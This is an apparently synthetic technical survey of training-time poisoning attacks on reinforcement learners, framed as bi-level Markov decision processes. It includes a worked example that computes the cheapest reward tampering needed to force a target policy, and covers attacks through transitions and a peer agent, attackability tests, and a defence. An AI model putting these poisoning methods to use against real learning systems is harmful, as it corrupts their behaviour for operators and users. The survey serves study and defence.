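# Attacks on Reinforcement Learners as Bi-level Markov Decision Processes

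## A learner inside an attacker's decision problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Such programs have beaten a world champion at Go and reached professional level in the video game Dota 2. Simpler related programs pick news articles, advertisements and search results for websites, as Jun, Ma and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018).

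Someone who tampers with a program's rewards, or with how its environment responds, while it is still learning can steer the behaviour it ends up with. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Tay, a chatbot that a group of Twitter users taught to make misogynistic and racist remarks shortly after its release in 2016.

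A bi-level Markov decision process describes this kind of attack as two decision problems with the same mathematical form, one nested in the other. At the lower level, the *learner* (the program under attack, which many papers call the victim) looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward. At the upper level, the *attacker* watches the learner's behaviour change and tries to steer it by deciding how to alter the learner's environment.

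### The learner's problem

A Markov decision process describes an environment by a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probability T(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s, a, s′) for each such move, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. For a delivery robot, the state might be its position and battery charge, and the actions might be the directions it can drive. The reward might be positive for each delivery and negative for a flat battery. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects what happens next.

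A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … of the rewards it collects. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about a third of the same reward now.

Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, finds a good policy without knowing the transition probabilities. The learner keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action: the return it can expect if it takes a in s and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each move it shifts one entry of the table towards what it has just seen:

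Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

Here α is the learning rate. A greedy learner always takes the action with the highest estimate. An ε-greedy learner usually does the same, but with a small probability ε it picks an action at random, so it can discover that an action with a low estimate is better than estimated. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, because real problems often have too many states to list.

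Each update multiplies the old estimate by 1 − α, so the influence of any single reward shrinks as later ones arrive, and an attacker can use this. With α = 0.5, the latest reward has a weight of 1/2, the one before it 1/4, and the one before that 1/8.

### Attacks during training and attacks on a finished policy

Most early work on attacking reinforcement learning dealt with policies that had stopped changing. In these test-time attacks, the attacker distorts the program's input, for instance by altering a few pixels of a video-game frame, so that the policy picks a bad action. The damage can be severe, but Zhang and colleagues observe that the policy itself does not change. The program therefore behaves normally again once the attack stops.

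Training-time attacks, also known as poisoning, interfere while the agent is still learning its policy. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes their aim as getting the agent to learn a *target policy* chosen by the attacker instead of the optimal one. The effect persists after the attacker leaves, at least until the learner resumes learning in a clean environment. In the definition Zhang and colleagues use, the attacker names a set of acceptable actions for each state, and can accept every action in states where it does not care what the learner does.

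Attacks on a fixed policy, like attacks during training, give the attacker a sequential decision problem. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that the best attack on a fixed policy is the solution of a Markov decision process, which the paper calls a meta-MDP. The fixed policy becomes part of that process's dynamics. The attacker has to remember only what has happened within the current time step, so a constant amount of memory is enough. That memory is not enough against a learner that still updates. Two learners can be in the same state and take the same action while holding quite different estimates, and the same false reward will then push those estimates in different directions. The attacker's state therefore has to describe the learner as well as the environment.

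*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) divides the work on training-time attacks into changes to the reward signal, changes to the learner's action before it takes effect, and changes to the environment itself, such as its transition probabilities. A survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adds the learner's observations and the policy as targets. A *tweak* is a single change the attacker makes to the lower-level environment, including its rewards. Which tweaks are realistic depends on the attacker's access. Xu (2023), in *Environment Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that falsifying rewards usually requires access to the learner's own perception or memory, whereas an outsider may well be able to change physical properties of the training environment, such as surface friction or the slope of the ground.

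The attacker's knowledge matters as much as its access. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows how the learner works, and in a black-box attack it does not. Papers variously apply these terms to the learner's algorithm, its current policy, or the dynamics of the environment, so an attack can be black-box with respect to the learner and white-box with respect to the environment.

### One alteration, chosen in advance

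The simplest way to write down a training-time attack gives the attacker a single move. Let u stand for the altered environment, let J(π; u) be the return that policy π earns in it, and let C be the *attack cost*, usually some mixture of how far the learner ends up from the target policy and how large the alteration is. The attacker's problem is then

min over u of C(u, π\*(u)), where π\*(u) maximises J(π; u) over all policies π.

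This is a bilevel optimisation problem in which the attacker chooses u, subject to the condition that the learner's policy is optimal given u. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a simple instance, where the attacker looks for the reward function closest to the true one (in Euclidean distance) that makes the target policy uniquely optimal. The target must be the only optimal policy because the learner could otherwise settle on another policy that tied with it.

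The nesting makes the problem hard to solve even in this form. To evaluate a candidate u, the attacker has to know what the learner would do in it, which means solving the learner's whole problem once for every candidate. This is feasible for small tabular problems. With neural networks, some methods instead try to differentiate through the learner's response, which *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) describes as requiring computationally intensive second-order derivatives.

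The one-shot form also assumes that the learner has finished learning. It represents the learner only by π\*(u), the policy it would have once it had learned everything there was to learn in environment u. It ignores the learner's starting estimates, the order in which it tries things and the time it takes. The attacker has therefore solved the wrong problem if the learner never reaches π\*(u).

### Many alterations, each answering the learner's progress

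The sequential form puts the learning process back in. It treats the upper level as a Markov decision process of its own, the tuple (Θ, U, F, c, γ_A):

- Θ is the set of attacker states. Each θ in Θ describes the learner at one moment, for example by its Q-table or the parameters of its policy.
- U is the set of available tweaks.
- F(θ′ | θ, u) is the probability that a learner in condition θ, after a stretch of learning in the environment as altered by u, ends up in condition θ′.
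- c(θ, u) is the attack cost for the round.
- γ_A is the attacker's discount factor, which has nothing to do with the learner's γ.

The attacker looks for a strategy σ, a rule that picks the next tweak from the current state, that minimises the expected discounted sum of the costs. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Transferable Environment Poisoning*, made this two-level form explicit for an attacker who changes the environment's dynamics at intervals during training.

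All the difficulty comes from the transition function F. It describes a learning algorithm, rather than physics or the rules of a game as in an ordinary decision problem, and the only general way to sample from it is to run the learner for a while and observe the result.

For the attacker's problem to be Markov, its state must include everything needed to predict what happens next, which can be more than the learner's condition. If the attacker's changes accumulate, the state must also include their running total, and the strategy that Xu and colleagues define takes both the learner's condition and this total as input. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker change each reward separately, in the middle of a learning step, so their attack state includes the learner's current state, its action, the next state and the true reward, as well as the whole Q-table.

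The two levels run on different time scales. One upper-level step, or *attack round*, begins with a tweak. The environment then stays fixed while the learner takes some number of steps and updates its policy. The attacker observes the result and chooses the next tweak. The length of a round is a design choice, ranging from a single reward to the learner's entire run until convergence, in which case the sequential problem becomes the one-shot problem.

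*Sampling Attacks on Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares two ways to time the attacker's updates while it is still searching for the best manipulation. In the intermittent version, the attacker waits for the learner's parameters to settle before each adjustment. In the persistent version, the attacker adjusts at every iteration, but with a learning rate so far below the learner's that the environment looks almost stationary to the learner. Intermittent attacks tended to find the optimum in fewer iterations, but they require the attacker to detect when the learner has settled. The one-shot assumption is approximately true in both versions because the manipulation changes slowly enough that the learner has always nearly finished responding to the last change.

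An attacker can also exploit the learner while its estimates are still changing. Zhang and colleagues distinguish non-adaptive attacks, in which the change to a reward depends only on the learner's state, action and next state, from adaptive attacks, in which it also depends on the learner's current estimates. A non-adaptive attacker therefore changes the reward for a given transition in the same way throughout training. An adaptive attacker can concentrate its changes where the learner is close to switching actions, stop once it has switched, and accept a worse immediate result to leave the learner in a condition that helps the attack later.

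### A worked example with two actions

A learner with one state and two actions, a and b, is enough to separate these possibilities. Future rewards play no role, so the Q-learning rule reduces to averaging the old estimate with the new reward. The true rewards are 1 for a and 0.4 for b. The learner currently estimates a at 1 and b at 0, its learning rate is 0.5, and it is greedy, so it takes a every time. The attacker wants it to take b, and may lower each reward for a by at most 1.5. The attack cost is the total reward removed. The attack is fully white-box, so the attacker knows the true rewards, the update rule and the estimates.

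In the one-shot form, if the attacker lowers every reward for a by the same amount u, action a yields a reward of 1 − u, and b becomes the better action once u exceeds 0.6. An attacker relying on this calculation would choose u slightly above 0.6.

A constant reduction of 0.6 would not work. The learner would receive 0.4 each time it takes a, and its estimate for a would fall from 1 to 0.7, then 0.55, then 0.475, approaching 0.4. Its estimate for b would stay at 0, because a greedy learner never tries b while its estimate for a is higher, and so never learns that the reward for b is 0.4. A reduction slightly above 0.6 would fail for the same reason. The attacker has to push the estimate for a below the learner's incorrect estimate of 0 for b, and a constant reduction can do that only if it exceeds 1.

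In the sequential form, the attacker's state is just the estimate for a, because the estimate for b does not change. A reduction of δ changes this estimate from q to 0.5q + 0.5(1 − δ). The attack ends when q drops below 0.

| Reductions to the reward for a | Estimate for a after each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 every time | 0.7, 0.55, 0.475, … towards 0.4 | never succeeds |
| 1.5, then 1.5 | 0.25, then −0.125 | 3.0 |
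| 1.5, then just over 1.25 | 0.25, then just below 0 | just over 2.75 |
| just over 1.0, then 1.5 | just below 0.5, then just below 0 | just over 2.5 |

Two full reductions, totaling 3.0, succeed but are more than the attacker needs. The estimate after the first round is 0.25, so an attacker who observes it can calculate that a second reduction of just over 1.25 is enough, which lowers the total by about a quarter of a unit. The attack with the smallest total makes the second reduction larger than the first, because half of the first reduction's effect has faded by the time the learner makes its next choice.

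The usual way to find this answer is to work backwards. From an estimate q below 0.5, one more reduction of just over 1 + q finishes the attack within the limit of 1.5. The attacker's first reduction therefore only has to bring the estimate to just under 0.5, which takes just over 1.0. Each additional unit in the first round lowers the reduction needed in the second by only half a unit. A longer attack wouldn't help either. The reductions together have to shift the final estimate by more than 1. The last one counts at half weight, so at the limit of 1.5 it contributes 0.75. Making up the other 0.25 takes a reduction of 1.0 one round earlier, or 2.0 two rounds earlier.

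In this example, reacting to the learner and planning ahead are separate advantages, and reacting alone helps little. Two equal reductions of just over 1.33, fixed in advance, have a total attack cost of about 2.67, which is lower than starting with a full reduction and then adjusting. Because nothing in the example is random, the attacker could even set the best schedule before the start and not observe the learner again. Observation helps when the attacker cannot predict what the learner will do.

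The saving also depends on the constant learning rate. A learner that keeps a plain average of all past rewards weights them equally, so a unit of corruption has the same effect whenever it arrives.

After the switch, the attacker can stop attacking. The learner takes b, receives 0.4, and raises its estimate for b to 0.2, then 0.3, and so on. Its estimate for a stays just below 0 because it never tries a again.

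### When the learner keeps exploring

A learner that sometimes acts at random is in one way easier to mislead. Its occasional tries of b raise its estimate of b towards 0.4, so the attacker only has to lower the estimate of a to just below 0.4, which takes a single reduction of just over 1.2. Exploration also makes a constant reduction work. For learners whose losses from bad choices grow only logarithmically with time, Jun and colleagues prove that lowering the reward of every non-target action by a fixed amount succeeds if and only if the amount exceeds the largest gap between a non-target action's true average reward and the target's. In the example the gap is 0.6, so a reduction of exactly 0.6 still fails and any larger one works, which matches the one-shot form. Exploration makes the assumption behind π\*(u) reasonable.

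The attack, however, never ends. Each random try of a gives the learner a reward of 1 unless the attacker changes it, and one or two unaltered rewards are enough to make the learner prefer a again. The attacker can vary the size of the changes, but over a long run the learner's estimate for a matches the average reward it receives for a. To hold the estimate below 0.4, the attacker must subtract more than 0.6 per try on average.

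The attacker's total cost therefore depends on how often the learner explores. If the learner picks at random in a tenth of all rounds, it tries a in about one round in twenty, and holding it to b for 1,000 rounds costs the attacker about 30. This cost grows in proportion to the length of training. If the learner instead explores with probability 1/t in round t, it makes only three or four random tries of a in those 1,000 rounds, and the cost is a little over 2. Jun and colleagues prove more generally that, for ε-greedy learners whose exploration decays as 1/t, the total cost grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

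Their attacker does this without knowing the true average rewards. Each time the learner picks a non-target action, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to bring that action's running average below the target's by a safety margin. The margin shrinks as the learner gathers more data on the target. The attacker cannot influence the rounds in which the learner explores, but with high probability the learner then chooses the target action in every other round.

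Raising the reward for the target action instead would require much more tampering, because the attacker would have to alter the reward every time the learner took that action, which in a successful attack is nearly every round. It would have no effect on the purely greedy learner, which never tries b and so would never receive the raised reward.

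## Choosing one altered environment before training starts

An attacker that can change the environment only once, before training starts, would normally have to solve the learner's whole problem for every environment it considers. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by using the fact that the attacker already knows which policy it wants the learner to adopt. The attacker changes either the rewards or the transition probabilities and tries to keep the change small. The attack is white-box with respect to the environment, because the attacker knows the true rewards and transitions, and black-box with respect to the learner's algorithm.

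### Turning two levels into one

Write π† for the target policy and ρ(π) for the average reward per step that a policy π collects over a long run. (Averages suit tasks with no natural end, such as keeping a warehouse stocked.) The attacker looks for the smallest alteration that satisfies

ρ(π†) ≥ ρ(π) + m for every other deterministic policy π,

where m is a positive margin. In any environment that meets these conditions, π† is the only optimal policy, so a learner that optimises will arrive at it. The attacker never has to compute π\*(u). The learner's maximisation has become a list of inequalities, and what remains is an ordinary optimisation problem with one level.

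The list is far too long to use as it stands, because an environment with 100 states and two actions has 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10³⁰. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker only needs to check the target policy's *neighbours*, the policies that differ from it in a single state. In this example, there are 100 neighbours.

The proof assumes that every policy keeps returning to every state. Suppose the target policy's return is at least m higher than that of each neighbour, meaning each policy that differs from it in one state. No change in a single state improves on the target, so by a standard result about Markov decision processes it is the only optimal policy. A policy that differs from the target in several states is therefore not optimal, and switching to the target's action in at least one of those states raises its return. Repeating such switches until only one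 difference is left produces a neighbour, which trails the target by at least m. Because no switch lowers the return, the original policy must also trail by at least m.

A second identity gives each inequality a concrete meaning. Let V(s) be the value of following the target policy from state s, and Q(s, a) the value of taking action a once in s and following the target afterwards, both measured relative to the long-run average. Let μ(s) be the fraction of time that the neighbour which takes a in s spends in that state. Then

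ρ(π†) − ρ(neighbour) = μ(s) · [V(s) − Q(s, a)].

The gap is the loss from deviating once in state s, multiplied by μ(s), how often the learner visits s. For the gap to reach m, the loss from each deviation must be at least m/μ(s), so a state that the learner seldom visits needs a larger penalty per visit.

### Changing rewards

When the attacker changes only the rewards, the learner moves between states as before, so the fraction of time each policy spends in each state is a known constant. A policy's average reward is a sum of rewards weighted by these fractions. This makes every inequality linear in the rewards, so the problem is convex and standard software finds the best solution. A solution always exists, because the attacker can lower the rewards for non-target actions as far as it needs to.

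If the attacker also leaves the rewards for target actions alone, it doesn't even need software. The best attack lowers the reward for each non-target action by

χ(s, a) = max(0, Q(s, a) − V(s) + m/μ(s)).

This is just enough to make the deviation lose m/μ(s). Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* that the answer does not depend on how the attacker measures an attack's size, because every other successful attack of this kind lowers each reward by at least as much.

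An attacker who may also raise the rewards for target actions can succeed at a lower cost. Rakhsha and colleagues show that this cost is at most the size of χ and at least α/2 times the largest entry of χ. The number α, which is between 0 and 1, measures how much the next-state distributions of different actions and states overlap in the worst case. When two actions lead to entirely different states, α is 0 and so is the lower bound.

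The two-action example from the previous section attains both bounds. Action a gives a reward of 1 and the target action b gives 0.4, so χ is 0.6 + m. If the attack is measured by its largest single change, the attacker can lower a's reward and raise b's by 0.3 + m/2 each. This equals the lower bound, because α is 1 when there is only one state. If the attack is measured by the sum of its changes, the total is 0.6 + m however the attacker divides them, which equals the upper bound.

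### Changing transitions

Attacking the transitions sometimes makes more sense than attacking the rewards. In inventory management, for example, the transitions depend on supply and demand, which an outsider may be able to influence. The same inequalities apply, but satisfying them at minimum cost is much harder.

The problem is difficult because altered transitions change how much time the learner spends in each state. Suppose a policy moves between two states, leaving the first with probability p and the second with probability q at each step. It spends a fraction q/(p + q) of its time in the first state. These fractions were constants in the reward attack, but now they depend nonlinearly on the attacker's choice. The constraints multiply unknown probabilities by unknown fractions, and the problem is in general not convex.

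It may also have no solution. If every state and action pays the same reward, no change to the transitions can make one policy better than another. Rakhsha and colleagues give a sufficient condition for success, based on a simple attack: whenever the learner takes a non-target action, send it more often to the state with the lowest value. This works if, for each action that needs to become worse,

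(immediate reward advantage of the target action) + (expected next-state value under the target action − lowest state value) − (a small correction) ≥ m(1 + D).

D is the longest expected travel time between any two states under the target policy. The correction comes from a rule that each transition probability must keep at least a fraction δ of its original value, so that no state becomes unreachable. There has to be a state bad enough to serve as a punishment. The lower bound on the cost is weaker than the one for rewards because it is proportional to δ, which is 0.0001 in the experiments.

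The transition attack becomes convex if the attacker leaves the target actions untouched. V is then a constant, and so is T(s′, s), the expected number of steps to get from s′ back to s under the target policy. The remaining nonlinear term, 1/μ(s), is the average time between visits to s, which equals 1 plus the expected time to return from wherever the deviation leads. The inequality for each state and non-target action becomes

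R(s, a) + Σ over s′ of P(s, a, s′) · [V(s′) + m T(s′, s)] ≤ V(s) + ρ(π†) − m,

where R is the reward and P the transition probability. This is linear in both. Each inequality involves only one state and one action, so the attacker can solve a separate small problem for each pair.

*Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the same work, extends the results to discounted returns and lets the attacker change rewards and transitions together. Suppose the size of an attack is measured by giving each unit of reward change a weight of C_r and each unit of probability change a weight of C_p. Moving probability from a good state to the worst one counts twice, because it changes two entries. For a learner with discount factor γ, this is more efficient than changing rewards when γ C_r times the difference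 in value between the two states exceeds 2C_p. With the paper's settings of C_r = 3, C_p = 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference must exceed about 0.67. The paper's upper bound on the weighted size comes from an attack that changes transitions while that is more efficient and makes up the rest with rewards.

### Experiments on planners and learners

Both papers use a chain of four states in which the learner can go left or right. A move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the learner lands in a random state. Two states give a reward of 0.5, one gives −0.5, and the experimenters vary the reward of the fourth from −5 to 5. The target policy is to go right in every state.

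Against a learner that plans using the altered environment, the reward attack always succeeded, and its cost rose with the margin. The transition attack had no solution for margins above 0.85 in the average-reward setting, or above about 0.75 in the discounted setting. The joint attack could have a much lower cost than either attack alone. Leaving the target actions untouched raised the cost considerably but made the problem much faster to solve, as the run times in the longer version of the paper show.

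| What the attacker changes | 4 states | 100 states |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 0.01 s | 0.61 s |
| Transitions | 3.09 s | 127 s |
| Rewards and transitions | 8.35 s | 273 s |
| Rewards and transitions, non-target actions only | 0.06 s | 1.27 s |

The two slow rows are also approximate. For them, the program generates random changes to the target actions that raise the target's return, solves the convex problem for each, and keeps the result with the lowest objective value.

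The same design works against a learner that starts out knowing nothing about its environment. The attacker computes the altered environment once and then, at every step, feeds the learner rewards and next states drawn from it. The guarantee depends on the learner's *regret*, the total reward it misses by not acting optimally from the start. Many standard algorithms have regret that grows more slowly than the number of steps. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the expected number of steps on which such a learner departs from the target is at most

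(μ_max / m) · (expected regret + a constant),

where μ_max is the largest fraction of time that any neighbour spends in the state where it deviates. A learner that learns efficiently is therefore easier to control. The formula also shows what the margin buys. Doubling m requires larger changes to the environment, but halves the factor in front of the regret.

An attack that incurs a small penalty against a planner can incur a large one against a learner, because the attacker is penalized for a change to a target action every time the learner takes that action. Leaving the target actions unchanged avoids this repeated penalty.

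The experiments followed this pattern for two learning algorithms. UCRL explores less as its estimates become more certain, and both its average rate of deviation and the attacker's average cost kept falling. Q-learning used a fixed exploration rate of 0.001, and its averages levelled off above zero because, as in the two-action example, the exploration never stops. The main experiments had at most nine states, so these results show that the method works as the theory predicts but provide little evidence about large problems.

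### Acting through a second agent

*Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker that cannot change rewards or transitions directly but controls another agent, the *peer*, in the same environment. The learner treats the peer as part of its surroundings and finds the best response to the peer's policy. By changing that policy, the attacker changes the learner's effective rewards and transitions without altering the environment itself. The attack cost is how far the new policy departs from the peer's default policy.

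This gives the attacker much less freedom, as a small example in the paper shows. The peer picks a or b. The learner picks a, b or nothing, and earns 1 for matching the peer, r for doing nothing and 0 for a mismatch. By default the peer always picks a, so the learner does too. The attacker wants the learner to do nothing. If the peer picks a with probability x, the learner can expect to earn x by picking a or 1 − x by picking b, so it can always get at least 0.5. The attack can therefore succeed only if r ≥ 0.5 + m, and only if the peer randomises. With r = 0.7 and m = 0.1, the peer has to pick a between 40% and 60% of the time, and 60% is the smallest change from its default. An attacker with access to the rewards could instead raise r to 1 + m, whatever its original value.

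Mohammadi and colleagues prove that even deciding whether an attack exists is NP-hard in general, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every environment unless P = NP. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses with three terms each. They convert any such list into a two-agent environment in which a suitable peer policy exists exactly when the list can be satisfied.

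This problem is difficult because the peer's policy enters each inequality twice, through the rewards and through the time the learner spends in each state. The number of inequalities is not the obstacle, because a version of the neighbour result still holds. The transition attack was tractable because the attacker could change the consequences of non-target actions and leave the target actions alone. The attacker cannot do that here, because the peer's choice in a state applies whatever the learner does there. Making one alternative worse may make another better, as it does in the matching example.

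When the peer influences only the learner's rewards, the time fractions no longer depend on the attacker and the problem is easy again. The first of the paper's two algorithms, *conservative policy search*, exploits this:

1. Calculate how much time the learner would spend in each state under the current peer policy, for the target and each of its neighbours.
2. Treat those fractions as fixed, and solve the resulting convex problem for a better peer policy. No action probability may change by more than a small amount (0.01 in the main experiments), so the fractions stay roughly right.
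3. Recalculate the true margin and repeat. At the end, return the cheapest policy found that achieves the required margin.

The margin can be negative during the search, so the search can start from a peer policy that does not work. If it finds no attack, one may still exist.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested the algorithm on a nine-state navigation task and on a warehouse where the learner orders stock and the peer sets demand. In the warehouse, the target policy was to restock to seven items. The algorithm found attacks with a lower attack cost than a simple hand-written peer policy, a variant that ignored cost, and a variant without the limit on step size. Large steps were especially unreliable in the warehouse, where some policies never visit certain states. Attack cost rose, and eventually the search found no solution, as the learner accepted policies further from the best one or the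 attacker controlled the peer less of the time.

Conservative policy search needs a full model of the environment. The second algorithm, *alternating policy updates*, uses neural networks and only needs to be able to run the agents. It trains the peer to imitate its own default policy while shrinking the gap between what the learner could earn and what the target policy would earn. To estimate that gap, it trains a simulated learner alongside the peer, with five times as many episodes per round as the peer gets. The algorithm therefore has to solve the learner's problem, which the inequalities had eliminated, but it does so only approximately.

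In the tests, a simulated agent earned more the closer it was to a goal, and the target policy was to stop some distance short of it. Mohammadi and colleagues trained five peers for each setting, then five new learners against each peer. When the algorithm gave enough weight to the attack, it brought learners closer to the target policy than simple hand-written peers did. Training the simulated learner helped when the agents moved along a line, but in two dimensions a variant with a fixed, random learner came about as close to the target. On the navigation task, the methods did not differ significantly.

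### Targets that no cheap reward attack can reach

A reward attack always has a solution when rewards are stored in a table, because the attacker can set each entry separately. Learners that have to generalise do not keep separate entries. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies *linear Markov decision processes*, in which a list of d numbers φ(s, a), called features, describes each state-action pair. The reward at step h of an episode is the weighted sum φ(s, a)·θ_h, where θ_h is a vector of weights, and the transition probabilities are also linear in the features. A table is the special case with one feature for each entry.

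Here, changing the reward of one action also changes the rewards of others. Suppose the features of a non-target action are exactly twice those of the target action. Its reward is then always twice the target's. If the target's reward is 0.4, the other action's is 0.8, and the attacker cannot lower one without lowering the other. The attacker could make both negative, so that the target has the higher reward, but it would then have to change the reward every time the learner took the target action.

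Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call an environment attackable if, against any learner whose regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes T, some attack makes the learner follow the target in nearly all episodes at a total cost that also grows more slowly than T. To test for this, they solve a convex problem. It looks for altered weights that maximise the margin by which the target action beats every alternative, subject to these constraints:

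- The margin must hold at every step and in every state that the target policy can reach.
- The rewards for target actions in those states stay the same, so the attacker pays nothing once the learner complies.
- The altered weight vector for each step has length at most √d, the same limit that applies to the true one.

The environment is attackable if and only if the best margin is positive. Earlier work on reinforcement learning mostly gave conditions under which an attack succeeds, and this result also identifies when it must fail. If the margin is positive, the altered weights are themselves the attack. If it is not, the authors show that LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm with no special defences, cannot be steered to the target with little tampering. One resistant algorithm is enough for an environment to count as robust, so other learners in the same environment may still be vulnerable.

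They also give a black-box version for an attacker who does not know the rewards or transitions. The attacker first steers the learner towards the target while collecting data, then estimates which penalties will keep it there. Under several further assumptions, including that the learner plans optimistically with an estimated model, the attack cost grows roughly as T^(3/4). If this procedure fails to find an attack, one may still exist.

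Few real tasks are exactly linear, so the experiments used a neural network to learn approximately linear features for three simulated control tasks. Different training runs produced different features, and the test could classify the same task as vulnerable in one run and robust in another. For each task, the authors collected 100 sets of features classified as vulnerable and 100 classified as robust, and attacked a learner for up to 20,000 episodes.

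| Task | Predicted vulnerable: cost levelled off | Predicted vulnerable: learner reached target | Predicted robust: cost did not level off | Predicted robust: learner missed target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah (running robot) | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| Mountain Car | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The test's predictions were good, but most of its errors were the kind that matters for safety, where it classified a case as robust and the learner still ended up adopting the attacker's policy. This happened in 7% to 12% of the cases it classified as robust. The test also assesses the task as represented by the learned features, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues caution that its result may not hold for the original task.

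### A learner that expects an optimised attack

An attacker who makes the smallest possible change leaves evidence of what it did, and *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* uses this evidence to build a defence. The learner receives the altered rewards and the true transitions, but not the true rewards. It assumes that the attacker changed the true rewards by the smallest Euclidean distance that gives the target policy a margin of m.

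The learner can identify the target immediately, because it is the optimal policy under the altered rewards. If the target beats a neighbour by more than m, the attacker did not need to change the rewards to widen that gap, since otherwise a smaller change would have sufficed. If the target beats a neighbour by exactly m, the attacker may have widened the gap by any amount. The possible true rewards are therefore the altered rewards plus any non-negative amounts along known directions, one for each neighbour that trails by exactly m.

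The learner then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case return across these cases. If a policy would lose reward along any of the directions, its worst-case return has no lower limit, so the learner rules it out. Among the remaining policies, the learner picks the one with the highest return under the altered rewards. The constraints are all linear in how often the policy visits each state and action, so the problem is easy to solve.

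In the two-action example with m = 0.1, the smallest Euclidean change lowers the reward for a from 1 to 0.65 and raises the reward for b from 0.4 to 0.75. An undefended learner takes b and earns its true reward of 0.4. A defended learner sees that b's reward is higher by exactly 0.1 and concludes that the true rewards are 0.65 + w for a and 0.75 − w for b, for some unknown w ≥ 0. Any policy that favours b could do arbitrarily badly. The best remaining choice is to take each action half the time, which earns 0.7 on average for every value of w. The defence halves the loss relative to always taking a, from 0.6 to 0.3.

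The defended policy is guaranteed to earn at least as much under the true rewards as it appears to earn under the altered ones. An undefended learner has no such guarantee. However, for some environments, there are possible true rewards under which the defended learner does worse than if it had adopted the target policy.

In the four-state chain, the target policy scored −0.42 under the true rewards, the defended policy 0.03 and the best policy 0.34. The defended policy also scored higher than the target policy in a nine-state navigation task and an 18-state grid whenever the learner's assumed upper limit on m was high enough.

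The defence can fail if the learner sets that limit too high or too low. If the limit is too high and there was no attack, the learner may abandon a policy that really was the best. Had the rewards of 0.65 and 0.75 been genuine, for example, the defended learner would have lost 0.05 per step. If the limit is too low, the learner trusts the altered rewards and adopts the target policy. An attacker who knows the limit can therefore defeat the defence by choosing a larger margin, though this requires a larger change. The authors leave this contest between attacker and learner to future work. Random noise in the altered rewards also weakens the defence, because it hides which neighbours trail by exactly m.

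The guarantee covers only attackers who solve the assumed problem. This excludes attackers who leave the rewards for target actions unchanged, which is the sensible way to attack a learner during training.

### What a fixed alteration leaves out

In all of these attacks, the attacker chooses the altered environment, or the peer's policy, based on the policy the learner will eventually reach, and cannot respond to the learner partway through training. Even the attacks on UCRL and Q-learning, which intervene at every step, are non-adaptive.

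An attacker who chooses one altered environment before training starts needs more time and money, but still succeeds if the learner explores enough. Against a purely greedy learner, the attack can fail entirely, as the two-action example showed. Rakhsha and colleagues noted in 2021 that attacks that respond to the learner's Q-table, such as those of Zhang and colleagues, can impose a target policy exponentially faster than attacks that ignore it.

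## Changing the learner's feedback step by step

An attacker who can change each piece of feedback as it arrives can respond to the learner's progress. In *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) worked out the mathematics of this kind of attack on simpler learners, which fit a model to a stream of data points.

After each data point z, such a learner updates its parameters from θ to f(θ, z). The attacker sees z first and may replace it with another point, z′. The attacker's penalty at each step combines the size of this change with the distance between the updated parameters and the attacker's target. The attacker chooses z′ based on θ and z, so this pair is the state of a control problem in which z′ is the action. The only randomness is in the next data point. The attacker does not know how the environment generates the points, but it can estimate this from the points it has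 already seen.

Zhang and Zhu solved the problem in two ways. One attacker replans at every step. It simulates a future by resampling past data, finds the best sequence of changes for that future, makes only the first change, and starts again. The other uses deep reinforcement learning to train a strategy once, then applies it without further planning. In one test, the learner had to find the centres of two overlapping groups of numbers, which were at −1 and +1. The attacker's goal was to make the learner place them at −3 and +3.

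| Attacker | Discounted cost over 500 steps |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 |
| Greedy (minimises the cost of the current step) | 3,372 |
| Replanning, 100 steps ahead | 1,265 |
| Strategy trained by deep reinforcement learning | 1,267 |
| Perfect knowledge of future data | 1,256 |

The greedy attacker achieved only about 11% of the possible reduction in penalties. It made small changes because the penalty for a large change outweighs the benefit within a single step, so it kept incurring penalties for the learner's distance from the target. The two planning attackers made large changes early and then needed only small ones to hold the centres in place. Greedy attacks also did little on ten real datasets.

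Zhang and Zhu left attacks on reinforcement learners to future work. Their method assumes that the next data point does not depend on the learner, but a reinforcement learner's policy determines what it sees next. An attacker who changes the learner's feedback therefore also changes the data the learner sees later.

### Attacking a Q-learner one reward at a time

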